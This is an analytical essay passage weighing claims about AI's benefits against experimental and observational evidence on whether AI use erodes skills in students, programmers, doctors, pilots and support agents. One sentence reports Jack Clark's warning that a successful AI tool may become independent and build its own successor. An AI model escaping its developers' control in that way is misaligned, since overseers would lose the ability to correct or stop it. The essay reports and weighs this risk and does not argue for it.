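Most arguments for AI are less philosophical. In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that children would have virtual tutors in any subject and any language. The same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, called building AI one of the best ways for our species to advance itself. All three help run companies that sell AI and need investors to believe in its future, so there is reason to be careful with their timelines, but the basic argument doesn't depend on trusting these three people.

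Expert help is scarce because experts' time is expensive. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that poor Americans received no help or too little with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Suppose a tenant owes $1,500 in rent and has a good defence against eviction. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and needs eight hours would cost $2,400, more than the rent owed, so the tenant goes to court alone. An AI system that prepared the same defence for $5 would give the tenant help they would otherwise go without, while a rich person would only save money on help they could already afford. Some experiments also find that AI helps weaker performers most, and researchers have begun trials of AI tutors.

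Some economists outside the companies make a similar case. David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2024 that AI could help people with less training do work that only doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts do now. Nurse practitioners, who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, already show that this can work. Autor presented this as something AI could do if people used it well, not as a forecast. His colleague Daron Acemoglu estimated that year that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over a decade. But Acemoglu relied on studies of far weaker systems than today's, so his figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

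The promise is stronger in medicine than in law, because curing one patient doesn't make another's treatment less effective. In law, an AI that prepares a tenant's defence for $5 can also prepare the landlord's claim for $5, and a landlord with a thousand flats may start many more cases. The tenant would still be better off than with no lawyer. But as Kulveit argued about personal AI, much depends on whether the other side can buy something better.

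Cheap AI experts would not resolve some of the critics' complaints. A patient with an excellent AI doctor is healthier and can do more with her life, but she has no share in the company that owns the doctor and no say in how it works. Clark also warns that the more the work succeeds, the more likely the tool is to become independent and perhaps build its own successor. If it became independent, his case for giving people a powerful tool would no longer hold.

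### A powerful but ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think both sides expect too much too soon. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They argued that researchers have to invent methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people then have to change how they work, and that each step can only go so fast. They considered the common conception of superintelligence incoherent. They expected people to stay in control of AI and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it, but they also expected some of the usual drawbacks of new technology under capitalism, such as inequality.

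Drug development illustrates these speed limits. Suppose it takes five years to find a drug and eight to test and approve it. If AI finds the drug in a week, patients still wait about eight years, down from thirteen. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accuse many heads of AI companies of ignoring such delays when predicting a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to the delays without asking whether they could be shortened, for example by using computer simulations to speed up testing.

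The main forecast covers decades, so the first twenty months are too short a period to test it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) told a conference in November that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". If that impression is right, it fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected of everyday use.

Developments in AI laboratories are harder to reconcile with their view. In 2025 they rejected the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, and so saw no need to plan for one. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that their framework holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He also acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. Little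 slows AI down in these fields, because new programs can be used without an eight-year trial.

Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. In July, they reported that expert reviewers had rejected the research papers they had AI agents write. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this gap, since a computer can check a proof. But their experiment predates METR's estimate that Anthropic had sped up. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, Narayanan's qualifier "unless and until" will soon be the most important part of the theory.

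Narayanan calls AI a "normal" technology, but he expects it to do any task people can specify precisely. In an interview quoted by the economist Arnold Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he says that people will do what is left, which may include working out what needs doing. He advises people to build skills now, and thinks those who rush to get rich before AI makes their skills worthless may waste the best chance in history to learn. His advice also carries a risk, because someone who spends five years learning a skill that AI then takes over has neither a job nor savings.

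If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Kaczynski's elite and Borretti's self-sufficient state are a long way off, because both need machines that can do everything. But deskilling doesn't require such machines, since Bainbridge's operators were already losing their skills to ordinary automation in 1983.

### Would skill matter if nobody needed it?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if everything went well. He imagines a "solved world", in which machines do all the work and people have already dealt with poverty, war and bad government. People would lose their jobs, but the bigger change would be that most effort would no longer be useful for anything. People now have to exercise to get fit, and study and practise to learn French. In a solved world, a pill could keep them fit and a device could put French straight into their heads.

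Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People could feel far more pleasure and pay closer attention to beauty. They could also choose goals that rule out shortcuts, such as climbing a mountain on foot rather than taking a helicopter. Other people can give us such goals too. If your friend wants a song you wrote yourself, a machine can't write it for you.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal scholar John Danaher argues that we should be glad to lose most paid work, because it puts people under a boss's control and takes over the rest of their lives. He worries more about what happens outside work. If machines also make the discoveries and solve the moral problems, people no longer bring about the things that matter most. Danaher considers having humans merge with machines to keep up, but he prefers a life built around games, in a broad sense. He draws on the philosopher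 Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball into the hole when they could carry it there.

Many people who value competence for its own sake needn't disagree with Bostrom and Danaher. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argued in *Achievement* (2015) that achievements are valuable largely because they are difficult, even when they produce nothing useful. If so, a chess player who trains for ten years has achieved something, even though any phone can play better. Losing skill would still matter in a solved world, because people without skills can't do difficult things. But it would matter much less which skills they had, so a surgeon who forgot how to operate and took up the cello might be no worse off.

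Being useful is harder to replace. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued in 2016 that work gives people four goods besides money: excellence, community, recognition and the chance to contribute to society. Games can provide the first three, but not the fourth. A nurse can finish a shift knowing that her patients needed her. If machines nursed better than she did, she could still come in, but patients who let her look after them would be doing her a favour. Bostrom can reply that a child may want a story only from her own grandmother. That is true, and being wanted by family and friends may be enough for some people, but it doesn't replace being needed by strangers, as the nurse was.

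Evidence about people without work is only partly relevant, because nobody has yet studied a whole society whose members grew up rich and knew they would never be needed. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed did less with their free time than before. They borrowed only about half as many books from the library. But they were also poor and had expected to work. Many retired people with good pensions enjoy themselves, though most of them can look back on decades of being useful.

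Bostrom's solved world also leaves out the most practical reason to keep a skill, which is that machines can fail or be used against people. He assumes that neither happens. Until that assumption holds, a town still needs someone who can run the waterworks by hand.

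## Does AI help leave people less able on their own?

A student who gets full marks with a chatbot may have learned the subject or copied the answers. To find out which, researchers have some people practise with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a large enough difference in test scores can be attributed to the AI. Most of these trials last about an hour and involve people who are learning or practising something, so they are better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling.

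Researchers often express the difference in standard deviations, which measure how spread out scores are. If AI lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average AI user does about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of the group without AI.

### After the help stops

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with either their usual materials or one of two chatbots based on GPT-4. One chatbot worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was a tutor that gave hints and withheld the answers. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems, and those with the tutor did 127 per cent better. All the students then took an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored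 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the group without AI.

Even the guided tutor, which more than doubled practice scores, did not improve exam scores. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. It is less clear from the trial why the ordinary chatbot did harm. The guided tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, whereas the ordinary one got about half of the problems wrong. Some students may have done badly because they learned its mistakes, which would matter less now that AI rarely gets school mathematics wrong.

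*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve, preloaded with the solutions, and could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning. People who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, against 74 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They also skipped 20 per cent, against 11 per cent. Wrong answers from the AI can't explain these results, because it had been given the solutions.

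Much of that gap may come from whom Liu and colleagues excluded. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore probably kept about 44 people who would have been removed if they had worked without AI. If those 44 solved a fifth of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 69 per cent, and the gap would shrink from 17 points to five or six.

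Liu and colleagues noticed the flaw and repeated the experiment with 667 people. This time everyone answered three easy questions before the AI appeared, and only people who got all three wrong or failed the attention check had to drop out. The two groups now lost about the same share of people. The group without AI had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. Former AI users then solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Former AI users skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The better experiment is therefore evidence that using AI slightly reduces later performance, but it doesn't establish that AI makes people give up.

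The third experiment used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. 168 people answered five questions with or without AI, then three more alone. On those three, the former AI users got 76 per cent right and the others 89 per cent, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. In this experiment the former AI users did skip more questions, 8 per cent against 1 per cent, although Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

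Nobody in these experiments earned more for a correct answer, so some people may have stopped trying once they lost the AI's help. That would be a real effect on motivation, but it would not mean they had become less able. Someone sitting an exam or doing a job would have more reason to carry on.

### Learning something new

The adults in the fraction experiments had mostly learned fractions at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a code library they had never used, which helps programs do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

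The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, a typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI had run into only one. People who supervise AI most need to spot its mistakes, so this is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. Both authors did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI to programmers and had no commercial reason to want this result.

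A trial with only 26 people in each group, though, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and small trials that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, found a difference of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the main trial's 0.74, and a larger trial might well find a smaller difference still. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so nobody had much reason to study the library.

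Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how much people relied on AI by deducting points for using it. Their 124 participants put six objects in order using five clues, and earned one point for each puzzle they solved. For 20 minutes, some could get hints from a simulated AI that was always right. One group lost 0.1 points per hint and another lost 0.18. Afterwards everyone worked alone. People who had never had hints had improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute since the start, compared with 1.66 in the group that lost 0.18 points per hint and 1.32 in the group that lost 0.1.

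The evidence for that order, which critics of AI would predict, is weak. Even if the hints had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large between the groups with no hints and cheap hints about one time in ten. The group with cheap hints was slower at the end, but all three groups were equally accurate. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never did, which makes any effect harder to see.

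The study that drew the most attention is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in 2025 by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used head sensors to measure brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. Some used ChatGPT, some used a search engine, and the rest used neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. Their poor recall isn't very surprising, because people have little reason to remember sentences they didn't write.

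The study by Kosmyna and colleagues is poor evidence that ChatGPT damages anyone's ability to think. To show a lasting effect, they needed ChatGPT users to write alone afterwards, but only nine did so, in a fourth session. Those nine had weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start, but the unaided writers had already practised writing that way three times. Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting in a published comment.

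### Does it matter how people use it?

People who ask AI to explain things often do better afterwards than people who ask it to do the work. Shen and Tamkin watched the programmers' screen recordings and sorted 24 of those who had AI into six groups.

| How the programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
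| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The highest score belongs to a group of two people. All the programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

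The second fraction experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Of the people who had AI, 61 per cent said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But the 12 per cent who said they never used the AI solved 89 per cent, while people who weren't given AI solved 77 per cent. Neither of these last two groups had help from AI, so it can't explain the difference between them. More likely, the people who chose not to use it were already more able or determined.

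People who ask for hints may also differ in ability or determination from people who ask for answers. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the three questions participants answered beforehand, but those questions were too easy to show who could solve the harder problems or who would keep trying. The experiment by Wu and colleagues has the same problem. Participants who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, but they too had chosen when to ask.

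Better evidence comes from trials that randomly choose which people to steer. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six trials that gave all learners the same AI but pushed some to do more of the thinking. This raised later scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four was the Turkish trial, where students with the guided tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam than those with the ordinary chatbot. Written advice helped in one trial but failed in another, where students at the University of Nottingham pasted fewer questions into ChatGPT but learned no more. So how people use AI affects what they learn, but telling them to use it well may not be enough.

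### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with good teaching. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students took one lesson in a class built around discussion and problem-solving, and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had written the solutions into the tutor and instructed it to reveal one step at a time. They tested the students straight after each lesson. The trial therefore shows what a carefully built tutor can do for strong students in the short run.

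AI tutors have also helped in much poorer schools, according to two trials that Contractor and Reyes describe. In Nigeria, secondary students who practised English with a chatbot in after-school sessions led by teachers scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than other students in their regular end-of-term exam. They also had extra lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. A trial in Sierra Leone covered 48 mathematics classes. In some of them, teachers used a guided tutor made by Google in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. Extra teaching is unlikely to explain that gain, because the tutor was part of ordinary lessons, but a Google team ran the trial.

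Critics of AI may find Contractor and Reyes's own trial harder to reconcile with their view, because it used ordinary ChatGPT. The trial gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI did 0.28 standard deviations better in an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The essays they wrote unaided at that point were also somewhat better. Cheating may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain, since more of the students with AI broke the rules of the first test. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

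These students may have gained, while the people doing fractions lost, partly because the two groups had to learn different things. People get better at fractions by practising, and GPT-5 did the fractions for them. The Middlebury students needed to understand new facts, which ChatGPT could explain, and they spent more of their time reading and less writing. They also earned a lottery ticket for every correct answer, and because they worked in a supervised laboratory, few had any reason to finish early. Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to save time and could then learn less overall.

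Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised students' unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other trials. Many of the trials used guided tutors, so the average doesn't show the effect of ordinary chatbots alone. The results range from a loss of 0.19 with the ordinary chatbot in Turkey to a gain of 0.86 in an engineering trial that taught students how to question the AI. The average leaves out trials with working adults, including the fraction experiments and the one with programmers.

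Not all trials with adults find harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who had used AI did no worse when they lost access to it, and that those with less education did slightly better than if they had never used it. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. If that result holds up, people may need to know a subject fairly well before they can learn from watching AI work on it.

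School districts have had to make policy on this evidence. In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Two months later, Education Week reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently. Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, accepts in its review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general chatbots without guardrails can harm critical thinking.

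The two districts therefore have some reason to keep ordinary chatbots away from students. The case for excluding guided tutors is much weaker, since the students who gained in Sierra Leone were in grades seven and eight, which both bans cover. Schools also can't easily enforce a ban at home, where students can most easily let AI do their homework.

### From ten minutes to several years

The fraction experiments gave people about ten minutes with AI. That is long enough to show that AI help reduces what people gain from practice, but not whether the loss lasts until the next morning, because Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards. Multiplying the result wouldn't give the effect of years of use either, since people who lose six points after eleven problems won't necessarily lose sixty after 110.

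The people without AI may well have done better because they had warmed up, since ten minutes with GPT-5 can't have erased what these adults had known for decades. The former AI users might have caught up after a few more problems. But a beginner who has AI do every exercise for three years has no old skill to recover. A short trial can also miss benefits that take time, such as someone taking up a subject they would have avoided without a patient tutor always available.

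A few studies have followed people for longer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing people after AI help ends, describes one that lasted several weeks. AI helped people judge claims while they used it, but their accuracy on new claims just afterwards fell from week to week.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) has the longest record, covering 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county over 30 months. After students began using AI, their scores on homework rose by 18 per cent and they finished it in 30 per cent less time. But their scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 24 and 18 per cent respectively, and the full loss took about two years to appear. If these findings are right, short trials greatly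 underestimate the harm.

However, the students chose when to start using AI, and reported the date later in a survey. A student who lost interest in school and so let a chatbot do the homework would produce the same pattern. The fall in monthly exam scores is also suspiciously large. At 1.4 standard deviations, it would take an average student down to about the bottom tenth. Strömberg and colleagues reply that averages over many subjects vary less than marks in one subject, and that the loss is about half as big by the usual measure. That is still several times the loss in the Turkish trial.

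About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework so quickly that they had probably copied it, and they accounted for most of the loss. Users who took as long as other students scored about as well in exams. The loss after five months of use also shrank, from around 25 per cent in early 2023 to around 16 per cent by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on American college placement tests, and a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies also suggest losses over longer periods, but neither assigned AI at random.

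### A trial that would settle it

To find out how years of AI use affect beginners, an education ministry could assign whole classes by lottery to one of three groups. One would practise mathematics without AI, a second with an ordinary chatbot and a third with a guided AI tutor. Students would decide how long to spend on their homework, because the time they save is part of the effect. Every six months for three years, they would take a supervised exam without AI, on new problems, at least a week after they last used it. The marks would have to count, so that everyone tried. The students should also take an exam with AI, since some may gain more from using it well than they lose without it.

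Such a trial need not be enormous. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each group, or 400 if *d* is 0.2. Students in the same class tend to have similar scores, so each adds less information. With 25 students in a class and 15 per cent of the variation in scores lying between classes, each group would need 4.6 times as many students, which is 1,840 students or about 74 classes. The trial in Sierra Leone already had 48 classes in all.

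If students with the ordinary chatbot fell further behind those without AI every year, never-skilling would be real and would build up over time. If the gap were no wider after three years than after six months, the harm would be small and fixed, and the critics would have been wrong to think it was growing. If students with the guided tutor kept up while those with the ordinary chatbot fell behind, schools would mainly need better software. After the last exam, every class could spend a month practising without AI. As with Greengrass's doctors, a quick recovery would suggest that students had forgotten the material rather than never learned it.

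The hardest part of such a trial would be keeping the control group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway. Students could do some of their practice in a supervised room, but nobody can supervise them for three years. AI will also have changed by the time the results arrive, so a trial that began in January 2027 would report in 2030 on a chatbot that hardly anyone still used. The findings about lost practice could still apply to any system that readily gives students the answer.

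## Do experienced workers and whole populations lose skill?

Short trials with learners can't show whether experienced workers lose skill after months of using AI. Most of the recent studies of this question have looked at a single medical procedure.

### The colonoscopy dispute

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a good measure of skill because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now analyse the video during the examination and mark possible growths.

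*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it only on certain days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

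But AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work may have left the doctors tired or short of time. The new patients may also have had fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination, or how long the doctors spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the centre where it had been highest, as we would expect if that centre had just had an unusually good three months.

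The days with AI give another reason for doubt. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. If a doctor with AI, even one who has lost some skill, finds at least as many growths as the same doctor once found without it, then about half of the six-point fall must be due to something else, such as different patients. That assumption could be wrong, because the AI can only mark what the camera shows, and a careless doctor may point the camera at less of the bowel. The fall to 25.3 per cent could also be due to chance.

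Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions.

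A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It followed doctors for three years at a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced got better even in the rooms without it, and weaker doctors stayed about the same. However, the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement for other reasons could have hidden a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but points out that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

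Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection*, noticed that the doctors in the Japanese data had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged two centimetres across, so AI would have made little difference to whether doctors saw them. The team thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had missed. This is plausible, but it also weakens their main result. If sicker patients tended to end up in the rooms without AI, they would have helped to keep the detection rate there high.

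The newest study is better designed to distinguish a habit from a lost skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse at the end than at the start.

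These results make it unlikely that the experienced Norwegian doctors lost as much skill as the Polish doctors seemed to, but they could have lost four points without the study detecting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore disappear once people stop using the tool. But AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may have mostly ignored it and never had the chance to become dependent on it.

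*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (October 2026), found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors in only one study, the Polish one. Sánchez chose the studies alone and didn't aim to be exhaustive, and the review's findings on lost skill leave out the Japanese and Norwegian studies, which looked for a loss and didn't find one. Health workers are more worried than this evidence warrants. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may turn out to be right, but a survey of fears doesn't measure how well anyone performs.

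### Pilots and accountants

Airlines have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automatic systems. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the moving map, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues thought pilots might keep these mental skills better if they followed the flight closely while the automation was flying.

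Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots can also get worse at flying by hand if they do it rarely enough. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported in 2016 that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. The mental skills are more relevant to AI, because people mostly use AI for thinking. But it may be worth losing some of these skills to gain the benefits of automation. Flying became much safer during the decades in which airlines automated it.

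*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest account of a workplace losing a skill. It describes an accounting firm that had for years used software to do the accounting for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software did not use AI. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants found they could no longer do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running, because the accounts kept coming out as usual.

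This is a case study of one firm, and nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived. Researchers also tend to hear about such firms because something has gone wrong, so a firm that dropped its software and carried on without difficulty is less likely to be studied. The case shows that a whole office can lose a skill without knowing it, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens.

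### Workers who kept some of what AI taught them

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI on the job comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. It was trained partly on the best agents' conversations.

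Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The newest and weakest agents gained about 30 per cent. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. New agents with the assistant were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six.

The assistant sometimes broke down. During these outages, agents who had used it for a while still finished conversations faster than they had before they got it. If they had only been copying its suggestions, they should have gone back to their old speed. The gain was larger among those who had followed its suggestions closely. We would expect the opposite if relying on AI made them less able. Contractor and Reyes count this as evidence that the agents learned.

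However, the outages were short, and the study measured how long conversations took, so we know less about whether the agents gave good answers on their own. The company also didn't randomly choose who got the assistant first. Support agents may be unusually well placed to learn because they deal with similar problems many times a week and read each suggestion before sending it, whereas a student can copy the answer to a fraction problem without reading how the chatbot got it.

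The small decline among the best agents resembles a result from a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customers' ratings rose most for the agents who had been in the bottom fifth and fell for those in the top fifth. This doesn't show that the top agents lost any skill, since they had the assistant at the time. They may have accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves. The experiment didn't examine long-term deskilling.

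### Are whole populations getting worse?

Some critics say that technology is making whole populations less intelligent. But for most of the twentieth century, intelligence test scores in many rich countries rose by about three points a decade, even as radio, television and pocket calculators spread. This rise is known as the Flynn effect. Scores have since begun to fall in several countries.

Norway has some of the best data because it used to test nearly all young men for military service. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, examined the scores of more than 730,000 men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the men born around 1975 and then fell. They also fell from older to younger brothers, by enough to account for the whole decline. This counts against two popular explanations, that less intelligent parents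 were having more children and that immigration had lowered the average. Either alone would lower the average but leave brothers born ten years apart with about the same scores.

So something about how these men grew up must have changed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg couldn't identify the change, but schools, diet and new media are possible causes. Generative AI isn't one, because the youngest of these men took the test around 2010, more than a decade before ChatGPT. Smartphones can't have started the decline either, since it began among men tested in the mid-1990s.

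The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Compared with roughly a decade earlier, literacy had improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere. Numeracy rose in eight countries. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so it can't have caused a change that took ten years. In some countries, part of the fall reflects an older population and more adults who grew up speaking another language.

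Neither set of results measures the effect AI has had since. The best attempt to measure it is by Rismanchian and colleagues, who used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which students have to solve by moving points and lines on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent practising word problems fell by 27 per cent in college and 31 per cent in high school, relative to graphing problems. It barely changed among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots.

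More than 400 American colleges also use ALEKS to decide which mathematics course new students should take. Many students take the test, practise, and then retake it. In 6,698 answers from supervised tests, Rismanchian and colleagues found that the odds of solving a word problem had fallen by 25 per cent relative to graphing problems. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent. It is hard to think of anything except AI that would explain both changes. We would expect the pandemic or poor teaching to have hurt graphing too, but it held steady.

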